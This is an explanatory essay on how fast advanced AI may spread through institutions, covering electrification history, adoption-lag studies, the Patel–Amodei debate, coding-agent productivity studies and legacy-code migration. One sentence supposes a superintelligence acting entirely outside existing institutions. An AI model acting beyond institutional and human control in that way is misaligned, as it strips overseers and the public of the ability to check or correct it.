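# Whether advanced AI can integrate itself into existing institutions or bypass them

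## Adoption lags, and the two ways AI might escape them

New technologies usually take a long time to change the organisations that use them. The *adoption lag* is the time between a technology becoming usable and coming into wide use, which was about forty years for electric power in American factories. *Diffusion* is the broader process by which a technology spreads through a society, including the changes in organisations, laws and habits that it needs. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will diffuse as slowly as earlier technologies did. This question is partly separate from how capable AI will become, because a person can believe that AI will soon outperform most doctors and bankers and still expect hospitals and banks to change slowly.

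If the lag persists, the world may have very capable AI for years while hospitals, power stations and armed forces run much as before. Patients would wait longer for better care, but regulators would have time to see what goes wrong in small deployments before large ones begin. If the lag shrinks to months, both the benefits and the mistakes arrive before anyone has written rules for them. The length of the lag matters most for *legacy institutions*, which have long-standing rules, staff, equipment and software, and for *safety-critical sectors*, such as medicine, transport and nuclear power, where failure can kill or do great damage. A public hospital, for example, is a legacy institution in a safety-critical sector.

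### Electric motors in steam-age factories

People who expect slow diffusion and people who expect fast diffusion both cite the electrification of American factories. In 1990, Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, used it to explain why national productivity figures had hardly moved after companies had spent heavily on computers for years. He argued that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity.

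A steam-age factory usually ran from a single engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the full length of each floor, while belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, the whole building could stop.

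Factory owners installed the first large motors without changing this arrangement. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors sat in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. The power came from a dam upriver.

Improvement came in stages. Under "group drive", each cluster of machines shared a motor and a short shaft. Under "unit drive", every machine had its own motor, so factories no longer needed overhead shafts. An unsigned online summary of David's 1990 paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, lists the gains this made possible: lighter buildings, since ceilings no longer had to carry shafting; single-storey plants; machines arranged in the order of the work; and repairs to one section while the rest kept running. Most of this required a new building, and an owner whose steam-driven mill still worked had little reason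 to put one up. Architects and electrical engineers also had to learn, site by site, how to design such factories.

All this took decades. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) dates the first central generating stations to 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors made up well under 0.5 per cent of the mechanical power capacity of American manufacturing. Their share reached roughly 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and passed one half only in the 1920s. Productivity growth also picked up late. Manufacturing output per hour grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year afterwards, on the figures Devine used, and David found a strong association between the surge of the 1920s and the move to unit drive.

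David warned against using this history to predict timing. He wrote in 2000 that close numerical matches between the spread of the dynamo and the spread of the computer were probably coincidence, and that nothing in the older case guaranteed that computers would ever produce a similar surge. The narrower lesson is that a technology's benefits arrive late when they depend on rebuilding whatever surrounds it. This may delay offices even more than mills, because a factory eventually wears out and has to be rebuilt, whereas wear never forces a company to redesign its records and procedures. David raised this difference himself in 1990, according to the online summary.

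### How long technologies have taken to arrive

Electrification is one case in one country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lag varied widely. In a 2008 draft of the paper, the average was 47 years and the standard deviation was 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variation, and differences between countries for only 18 per cent.

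The method infers the date of arrival from the way use of a technology grows afterwards. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization that extends this line of research, give a basic version of the curve. Leaving out the error term, it is:

*y* = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of the output that a country produces with the technology in year *t*, *τ* is the year of invention, and *D* is the adoption lag. The last term climbs steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens. Economists can therefore use the bend in a country's curve to estimate how long ago the technology arrived there. The height of the curve, *a*, reflects how heavily the country uses the technology after it arrives.

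Fink and colleagues estimate an average adoption lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. A selection of their estimates shows the range.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
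| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Adoption lags have clearly shortened. On these estimates, the lag falls by about 1.1 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented, or by roughly two-thirds over a century. Comin and Hobijn found this acceleration throughout the whole two hundred years, so it is not an effect of the digital age alone. Solar power and electric cars are the obvious exceptions.

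These findings should be applied to AI with care, because the studies measure lag from invention. They date solar power from a cell made at Bell Labs in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973. The lag therefore includes years when the product was too expensive or too crude for most buyers, and it would be shorter if measured from when the technology became usable.

The measured lag also ends when a technology arrives, which can be long before it is fully used. The 4G figure is based on how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. By a similar measure, American manufacturing adopted electric power almost at once, since Devine dated the first probable use of a motor in a factory to 1883, a year after Edison began selling electricity. But factories did not get the main benefit for nearly four more decades. *If Technology Has Arrived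 Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that over two centuries the adoption lags of rich and poor countries converged, while the depth of use after a technology arrived diverged. A language model that anyone can open in a browser has already arrived in this sense, but it may be a long time before a hospital reorganises its work around one.

### Why dangerous work may stay slow

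The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general argument about AI on this difference between arrival and use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate four things that people often conflate. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* is the development of products and applications that use those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology. *Diffusion* is the social process through which adoption rises, which may require new norms, laws and ways of organising firms. They think that most of the benefits and risks come from deployment, and that their argument holds even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. Refuting it would therefore take a run of fast deployments in hospitals or power stations, not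 just spectacular inventions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's firmest prediction is that slow adoption will remain the norm wherever errors have serious consequences. They base it partly on a survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will suffer maltreatment. Most of these systems still used decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression on a few hand-picked variables. They attribute much of the delay to safety, because complex models fail in ways that are hard to find beforehand.

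They illustrate the danger with a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its inputs during development had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent foresight came from physicians who had already spotted the problem.

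This evidence supports the prediction less firmly than it might seem to. Courts and insurers may still use old statistical methods because newer ones predict people's lives little better. If so, the delay would not carry over to a product that worked much better. The sepsis tool is a good reason to want slow diffusion in medicine, but hospitals adopted it despite its flaws. Driverless cars support the prediction better. Developers improved the cars by driving them, collecting data and moving on to harder conditions. This took more than twenty years because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the one before, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours.

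Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow adoption outside dangerous work to habit and organisation. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, yet that use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and concern much weaker tools than today's, but they illustrate how far a count of users can overstate the amount of work that has changed.

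### Self-integration and bypass

When factories adopted electricity, people did all the work of integrating it. Engineers and architects had to design the new factory, and managers had to reorganise the work inside it. *Self-integration* would mean AI doing the work needed for its own use: learning the job, connecting the software and redesigning the procedures. The usual candidate is an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software, and sometimes machines, with little human direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models mainly drafted and staff revised and checked, describes how this might happen. Highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, remove the obstacles to their own deployment and learn on the job in ways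 that existing AI cannot, while competition between companies and between states pushed everyone to let them. If that is right, the dynamo is a poor guide to AI adoption, because dynamos could not redesign the factories that used them. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten. AI may then have to learn separately inside each firm, and privacy concerns limit what firms will share.

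The other route is a *bypass*, which means getting a result without going through the institution normally responsible for it. In *Bypasses institucionais no Brasil*, the legal scholar Mariana Mota Prado (2021) defines a deliberate version, the institutional bypass, as a reform that creates a new pathway intended to work better, without trying to modify the existing institution. This appeals to reformers because it can get past the resistance that a direct attempt at change would meet.

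Her example is Poupatempo (roughly "time-saver"), a network of centres in the Brazilian state of São Paulo that bring different public services together in one place. The most popular services are identity cards, criminal record certificates, work booklets and driving licences, according to Pomela's *An Overview of Poupatempo*. Prodesp, the state company that runs the centres, gives 1997 as the starting date in *Relatório Resultados do Poupatempo em 2024* (2025) and reports 245 centres and 45 million in-person services for 2024 in *Agilidade e Inovação perto de você* (2025). *How Innovative Was the Poupatempo Experience in Brazil?* (Mota Prado and da Matta Chasin, 2011) had already presented the scheme as a potentially successful strategy for institutional reform.

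But Poupatempo is a state government project, which limits what we can learn from it about AI. Its centres had the government's authority to bypass slow procedures, and a driving licence from one of them is valid because the state recognises it. A company whose AI prescribes medicine without a doctor may or may not have that kind of backing. If it doesn't, it is bypassing the government's authority as well as slow procedures, which is a much more serious step. The extreme case is a *superintelligence*, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, that acts entirely outside existing institutions.

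Both routes face the same three constraints. Regulation can forbid a use until an authority has examined it, however quickly the applicant prepares the paperwork. Physical capital, such as reactors, vehicles and laboratories, takes time and money to build. *Legitimacy* is the accepted right of a body to make decisions that bind others. It can mean either that people accept those decisions or that they have good reason to.

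### What adoption data can settle

Sarma and colleagues judge that figures on current use may not settle how strong these constraints are. Diffusion looks fast from ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users within two months of its launch, but slow from Danish labour-market records, which showed minimal effects up to early 2024. Users' reports of their own gains are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had sped them up by 20 per cent.

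Weak productivity figures are what one would expect either if AI were integrating slowly or if it were in the early years of a transformation as large as electrification. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on training, software and reorganisation and see the return only later. Believers in rapid diffusion add that figures for today's tools are not evidence about systems that could remove the obstacles to their own adoption. This argument is hard to refute or test, because its holders can attribute any slow adoption so far to the weakness of existing systems.

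Sarma and colleagues suggest two things that might resolve the matter: observing what happens when far more capable systems encounter the barriers, or a theory of how much capability is needed to overcome organisational and regulatory friction. Nobody has a convincing theory of that kind, but the observation has begun. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those behind the figures above, and their use in particular sectors is now running into regulation, old software and construction schedules.

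In particular cases, one can also look for the *bottleneck*, a slow step that limits the speed of the whole however fast the other steps become. If a project takes ten years and spends eight of them waiting on one step, an AI system that made everything else instantaneous would still leave eight years, while one that only halved the slow step would cut the total to six. The first task in any case is therefore to identify the slow step. The next is to determine whether AI shortened that step or only the work around it and, if the step stayed slow, whether anyone could avoid it.

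## Coding agents in large companies

Software development is the most favourable case for self-integration. A programmer can install a *coding agent*, an AI agent that reads, writes and tests code, in a few minutes. The work is digital, and the code contains much of what a newcomer has to learn about a program. If AI cannot shorten the adoption lag in software companies, it is unlikely to do so in hospitals. Success in software would be weaker evidence about hospitals, where much of the work is physical and much of the knowledge is unwritten.

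### The argument, premise by premise

The best-known version of the argument is in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that chatbots would develop into something like "drop-in remote worker replacements". He expected the improvement to come from larger computers, better algorithms and what he called "unhobbling", which means removing simple handicaps so that a model can use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools. He thought it strikingly plausible that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

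A company usually has to reorganise to get much out of a new machine. It could adopt an AI that works as a "drop-in" remote worker without changing anything else, because it already has a place for remote workers, with a login, a manager and a list of tasks.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing advanced AI to an immigrant rather than to a new technology. We expect a new technology to take decades to enter the economy, but an immigrant who is already educated, used to the culture and entrepreneurial can find a place in years, months or even weeks, because the immigrant takes the initiative and works out where the opportunities are. AI that could do this did not yet exist when Byrnes wrote, and he expected it to need a new type of learning algorithm, so slow adoption of today's tools does not count against his comparison.

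The comparison to immigrants has a weakness, because even immigrants integrate more slowly into jobs that require more trust. An able immigrant may find odd jobs within weeks, but a bank will not put a stranger in charge of an important trading desk that quickly, and an immigrant doctor still needs a licence.

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier technologies spread slowly mainly because people had to do the work of fitting them in.
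2. A sufficiently capable AI can do that work itself.
3. Such an AI is easier for an organisation to take on than a person is.
4. Organisations will give it the access and authority that it needs, or lose their business to rivals that do.

If all four are true, the adoption lag should shrink from decades to about the time that a company needs to hire someone.

The first premise fits factory electrification fairly well, although mill owners also didn't want to replace buildings that still worked. The second premise, to which Byrnes's proviso applies, is a claim about ability. It also distinguishes a *complement*, which makes a worker more productive once the worker has learned to use it, from a *substitute*, which does the job instead. Someone who starts generating illustrations instead of commissioning them has finished adopting AI the same day. The argument is about substitutes, but most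 of the evidence so far is about complements.

The fourth premise is mainly about organisations. The competition it appeals to is a kind of bypass. A new company designed around AI agents has nothing to reorganise, and it can take customers from an older company that moves slowly. But this takes as long as customers take to switch, and in a sector that requires a licence, the new company must also wait to get one.

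### Patel and Amodei on diffusion

The clearest defence of the third premise came in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel argued that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people use slow adoption as a comforting excuse when a model cannot do something.

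Patel compared adopting AI with hiring people. Hiring is slow and uncertain, yet employers pay more than $50 trillion in wages because workers are useful. AI should be much easier to take on, because it can read a company's messages and documents in minutes and its copies can share what they know. Any human hire may also turn out badly, but an employer that has vetted an AI model can use as many copies as it likes. If AI could do these jobs, companies would be adopting it more readily than they hire people. Patel concluded that slow diffusion could not explain why this was not happening, and that the models must lack some ability that employees have.

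Amodei agreed that existing models fell well short of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but he still thought much of the delay in adoption was real. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which any developer can set up easily. Individual enthusiasts and young start-ups adopt such a product many months before a large company that sells food does. In the large company, lawyers have to approve it and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Senior managers have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, explain the decision to people two levels below them, and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Someone may also have to change security permissions or rewrite an old program that checks code before release. Amodei said the model can do the rewriting, but somebody has to tell it to. He expected AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology,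 "but not infinitely fast".

Amodei's example is strong because both companies adopt the same product. If a start-up adopts Claude Code in a week and a food distributor takes a year, the model's general capabilities can hardly explain the difference. Patel could reply that the model may be less useful to the distributor because the distributor's code is older and stranger. The evidence below suggests that this reply is partly right.

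Amodei sells AI, so he has an interest in blaming slow adoption on his customers' procedures rather than his product. But Anthropic's spending is consistent with what he said. The company has to reserve data centres a year or two before it needs them, and he said it would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing for $1 trillion of annual revenue and received $800 billion. He was fairly confident that the "country of geniuses" would exist within a few years, but he thought that trillions of dollars in revenue could follow one or two years later, or conceivably five. He therefore bought less computing than he would have if he had expected immediate adoption.

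### Delays that a perfect worker would also meet

Some of these delays occur because models lack certain abilities, and better models would remove them. Patel, for example, said he had tried for years to use language models for tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, and he rated the results at about seven out of ten. He still hired people because a human editor learns his preferences over several months, and the model did not. He suggested that coding had advanced quickly because the code serves as a written memory that most jobs lack. Amodei took this as support for his view that a model reading the code at the start of a task can learn in one sitting what a new employee might need six months to learn.

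Other delays would hold up even a perfect worker. Lawyers would still have to read the contract, somebody would have to approve the budget, and the security team would have to decide which systems the worker could access. The company cannot tell that the worker is perfect, so it would apply the same checks it applies to anyone.

Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out how much preparation companies have already done for human employees. They have standard contracts, references and access rules, and the law on who pays when an employee causes damage is settled. Many companies are still writing the equivalent for AI agents. Some of this delay should occur only once, since the second agent can use the rules written for the first, so Patel's point may become stronger with time.

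His point about copies is weaker. Copies of a vetted model share its faults as well as its strengths, so an error that the vetting missed can appear in every copy at once. Vendors also replace their models, and an employer that has vetted one version may not have vetted the next. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a study based on interviews with practitioners, describes a company that needed old model versions to remain available so that it could reproduce earlier results. Continued access therefore became an issue for its contracts with outside vendors.

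Code review is harder to classify. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually check before anyone merges it into the main version. Companies checked human code in the same way before agents existed, and even a perfect programmer would have had to wait for review. Better agents would therefore not necessarily end the delay.

### A company that doubled its output of code changes

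In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company was keen on AI and did not limit its developers' use of the commercial tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to the industry average.

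The company did not meet its target until the tenth month. Developers active in a given month opened an average of 21.2 pull requests each in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written.

People can cheat on a target of this kind by splitting each piece of work in two, which doubles the count. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the additional code was.

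To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person began using the tools. One of their equations, leaving out the error term, is:

log(*y*) = *α* + *β*₁·*Adopted* + *β*₂·log(1 + *CumAI*) + *θ*·*Post*

Here *y* is the number of pull requests a developer opened in a month, and *α* is a constant for that developer. *Adopted* equals 1 in months when the developer used AI, *CumAI* is the number of lines AI had written for the developer up to the previous month, and *Post* equals 1 after the chief technology officer's announcement. At the level of use in April 2026, starting to use AI contributed 0.14, accumulated use 0.45 and the announcement −0.05, for a total of 0.54. Because the equation uses logarithms, output was *e*^0.54, or about 1.7, times as high as before.

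He and colleagues prefer a stricter version that removes anything affecting the whole company in a given month, which gives a factor of 1.46. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect of adoption at about 14 and 18 per cent. Neither figure was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Pull requests certainly doubled, but how much of the increase AI caused is much less certain.

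The reason accumulated use contributed so much matters for the second premise. If developers produced more because they had slowly learned how to work with agents, then people were still doing the integration, at the pace they could learn. If they produced more because Anthropic released stronger models during the same months, the early shortfall came from the earlier models' lack of ability, as Patel would expect. The study could not separate these explanations. In its test, an imaginary model release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

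In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and found that the effects of AI tools followed the timing of major model launches. They concluded that most of the growth in the effect of interactive agents came from better models, and that practice mattered less. If they are right, companies that adopt later will not have to repeat the whole ten months, because they will start with a stronger model.

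In *repositories* (the stores that hold a project's code) created since 2022, adoption raised output by 44 per cent. In older ones the estimated gain was 12 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern programming technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. But the difference supports the reply Patel could make, that an agent which works well at a start-up may be less useful at an old company. The company studied here was founded on code first written in 2012, which is recent compared with the code at a typical bank.

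### Who checks the code

The number of pull requests at this company more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

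So human review became the bottleneck, and the company got past it partly by having fewer people review the code. This was a small bypass, and it was easy because the company had made the rule itself and didn't need a regulator's approval to relax it. A bank or a medical device manufacturer may not have that freedom.

It is less clear whether the bypass was safe. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss slower problems, such as working code that nobody will understand in three years.

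Their results also show that AI did little of the integration itself. Executives set the target and bought the tools, and developers chose when to start using them and how heavily. The company decided which changes could skip human review. AI wrote most of the code and checked much of it, but people made the organisational changes that allowed it to do so.

### From written code to released software

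Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain in coding remains at the later stages, between a pull request and a product that people use. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Their data cover three generations of tools: *autocomplete*, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which work alongside the person; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a finished pull request. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes, and a *release* is a published, numbered version of the software.

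| Stage | Output with autocomplete (before = 1) | Output with all three generations (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

With all three generations of AI coding tools, developers made 180 per cent more commits but only 30 per cent more releases. The comparison is slightly unfair because Demirer and colleagues left autonomous agents out of the release figure, as these agents could not publish releases directly. Without autonomous agents, commits still rose by about 140 per cent, far more than releases.

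AI also makes code wordier, which inflates the first row, but wordiness cannot explain why commits grew so much more than releases. The increase in commits also doesn't seem to arise simply because developers adopt new tools in busy periods. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, settled at about 23 per cent more commits, compared with 109 per cent for those who adopted interactive agents.

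Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. In its standard form, with every quantity set to 1 before AI and with their estimates filled in, the relationship is:

*Y* = (0.75·*X*⁻³ + 0.25·*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

*Y* is the output of a stage, *X* is what arrives from the previous stage, and *H* is human effort at that stage. The exponents follow from an estimated *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. A value so far below 1 means that the two inputs are needed in nearly fixed proportions. Tripling *X* while *H* stays the same raises output by 53 per cent, and even an infinite *X* would raise it by only 59 per cent.

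The losses accumulate from stage to stage. On these numbers, if AI sped up only the writing of code, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, had already raised releases by about 10 per cent, so it had achieved nearly all of the possible gain. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, so we should not rely on the exact figures.

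Interactive agents raised releases by a further 20 per cent, which is more than faster writing alone would allow in this model, so they must have helped with later stages too. Demirer and colleagues observed that the bottleneck moves to later stages as the tools improve, and they expect the gap between writing and shipping to narrow if AI takes over more of the later work. This is the main reason not to treat the 30 per cent as a permanent limit. Their data end in early 2026, and the models have improved considerably since then.

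Customers may be slower to change than developers. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000 to 50,000 before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, on the iPhone or in the other app stores where Demirer and colleagues could measure it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 per cent. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may have only so much attention for new apps, a limit that even a perfect programmer would have met. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

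Amodei's estimate for AI companies themselves was similarly modest. In February 2026 he said coding models had sped up their work by perhaps 15 to 20 per cent in total, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier, although some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code. He expected the speed-up to keep growing as the company removed the remaining obstacles. If the gain was still this small at a company with every reason to use its own product, legal review and procurement cannot fully explain the delay elsewhere.

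### What keeps agents out of production

Most of the software that large companies write for their own use is not public on GitHub, so interviews by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues are more informative about it. They asked 16 practitioners at 12 companies, seven of which had more than 1,000 employees, which AI systems had become part of everyday development and which were still experiments.

Seven of the companies used AI only as an assistant in everyday work. Four had given agents limited tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one ran several agents together. None let agents build complete software from a general instruction. In four companies, experimental systems could do more than the company allowed in regular use. The sample is small and over-represents people who already know about AI, so adoption elsewhere may be even slower.

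One common obstacle was that requirements, designs, regulations and code were scattered across separate places that different teams maintained. One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers when the agents did not have all the information. The claim that an AI can read a company's files in minutes therefore holds only if somebody has put the files where it can reach them and the files are up to date. Agents also did poorly with programming languages and hardware that a company had invented itself, because their training data contained little about either.

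Confidentiality also limited how capable some companies' agents could be. These companies would not let their code leave their own computers, so they had to run smaller models that were less capable than those in the cloud. An employee under contract would not have faced this obstacle.

Companies also had difficulty proving that agents and their code would behave as intended. At one company under safety regulation, an experimental group of agents could work through possible malfunctions, judge the severity of each and produce a table of requirements. But safety rules required documented limits on how a tool behaves, and the company could not supply them for a system that may answer the same question differently on different days. Ordinary tests can catch many errors in code but cannot establish that a program does what its designers intended. Human review therefore remained the final check,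 and at one safety-regulated company two people had to review code.

Better models might make fewer mistakes without solving this problem. The company would still have to collect evidence that satisfied somebody else, which takes time even when the answer is favourable. Despite these obstacles, agents produced large gains on limited tasks. At another company, code-review agents reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours.

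The importance of written information may also explain which companies adopt AI first. Firms that invested in remote work early in the pandemic are now adopting AI faster than their peers and relying less on new remote hires, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You*, which summarises research by the economist Gregor Schubert. Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" has an easier time where earlier remote workers have already moved the job into shared files and messages. But in those firms, people did part of the integration years before the AI arrived. Some of the firms may also just like new technology, which would produce the same pattern.

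### Users, revenue and human installers

Coding tools have spread very fast by most counts of users. He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which more than 70 per cent of developers reported using AI every day. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to coding agents as of 1 December 2026, 83 per cent of them to Claude Code. The total mixes units, counting commits for some agents and pull requests for others. Neither figure measures how many large companies have changed the way they work.

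Revenue is a stricter test, because a company that pays for a tool has at least approved the spending. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and that the company added another few billion in January 2026. Some large customers were skipping parts of their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code sooner. This is evidence against the idea that large organisations always take decades to adopt new technology.

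But revenue measures what customers spend, which can grow much faster than what they produce. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. If other customers are similar, the growth in AI companies' revenue greatly overstates the growth in their customers' output. The spending may still be worthwhile, since $856 is a small part of the monthly cost of employing a programmer.

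Customers evidently still need engineers and consultants to install agents, which they would not if AI could integrate itself. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of a group that has designed and installed agents at several organisations and includes employees of the consultancies Deloitte and Accenture. It recommends small teams of people, assisted by AI, who work closely with the staff whose tasks the agents will take over. AI companies also put human effort into adoption. Amodei said that Anthropic had conversations every day about how a customer's managers would justify buying the product and introduce it to their developers.

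The continued need for people does not prove that the models are incapable, since customers may want a person they can question and hold responsible, and consultants have an obvious reason to recommend consultancy. How these people spend their time is more informative. Bandara and colleagues report that AI can now do much of the technical part, including connecting tools and writing large portions of the software around an agent. In their experience, the hard part is now deciding what to automate, learning how the work is really done and settling where a human should keep control.

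A better agent could take on the remaining task of learning how the work is really done by interviewing the staff, watching how they handle exceptions and writing down what it learned. The other task, deciding where a human should keep control, is a matter of authority, however capable the agent is. An agent might give excellent advice on it, but a company that let the agent make the decision would already have handed over some of that control.

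## Rewriting old software in banks and government

Coding agents help most with recent code, but banks and public agencies run some of the oldest code in use. Much of it is in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that banks, insurers and governments adopted to handle large volumes of records. Fortune (2023) very roughly estimated that between 220 billion and 800 billion lines are still in use. An Accenture executive quoted in the magazine said the core systems of most major banks rely on COBOL. The US government has processed student aid applications since 1973 with a system of about a million lines of code.

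### Why the old programs are still running

Owners have little reason to replace a program that works, and unlike a steam-age mill, it never wears out. Staff keep adding to it instead, to handle a change in tax law, the accounts of a bank that the company has bought, or an exception for one group of claimants. After forty years the code may be the only complete record of the rules, and the people who wrote it have retired. Some of those rules began as mistakes. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express, 2026) describes "broken-as-usual" cases, in which a system departs from its original design but the departure has become part of the product over time.

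A replacement system can also do great damage as soon as it goes live. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about five million customers, moved to a different banking system. The customers' data transferred intact, but the new system immediately began to fail in branches, on the telephone and online, and the bank did not return to normal until December. British regulators later fined it £48.65 million. TSB was not translating an old program line by line, so its failure is better evidence about the risks of switching systems than about rewriting COBOL.

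### The steps of a migration

Moving from an old program to a new one is called a *migration*. It usually follows the steps below, although teams often have to go back to an earlier one.

| Step | What AI agents can take on | What the institution has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Tracing how data moves through the program | Access to the code and to everything connected to it |
| Recovering undocumented rules | Drafting a specification | Staff who can confirm what the program is meant to do |
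| Translating | Writing most or all of the new code | A decision on whether to keep old faults |
| Testing against the old system | Inventing test cases and repairing errors | Agreement on which differences matter |
| Running both side by side | Comparing results and tracing mismatches | Access to live records |
| Switching over | Preparing the move and a way back | Approval from someone who will answer for the result |

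### Rules that the agent left out

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) measured how much of an old program an agent can recover. The program manages shopping malls, is more than twenty years old and in daily use, and is written in a language that Microsoft discontinued in 2008. Alves, who maintains it, went through twelve of its features by hand and listed 331 items that a replacement would have to reproduce: 160 business rules and 171 database operations. Claude Code then rewrote each feature in a modern language, in a single attempt without human help.

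The agent reproduced 70 per cent of the items overall, with 92 per cent in the simple features but only 47 per cent in the two complex ones. Together, the twelve attempts took 59 minutes and cost about $50.

In 94 of its 100 failures, the agent had left something out, although it had the old code available. The other six were faulty code. The old purchasing module, for example, e-mailed a manager when a request needed approval and held the request until the manager agreed. The new version saved the request and never sent the e-mail. Omissions like this are hard to notice, because the new program runs and looks finished. The agent was especially likely to miss rules in the code behind on-screen forms, away from the main business logic.

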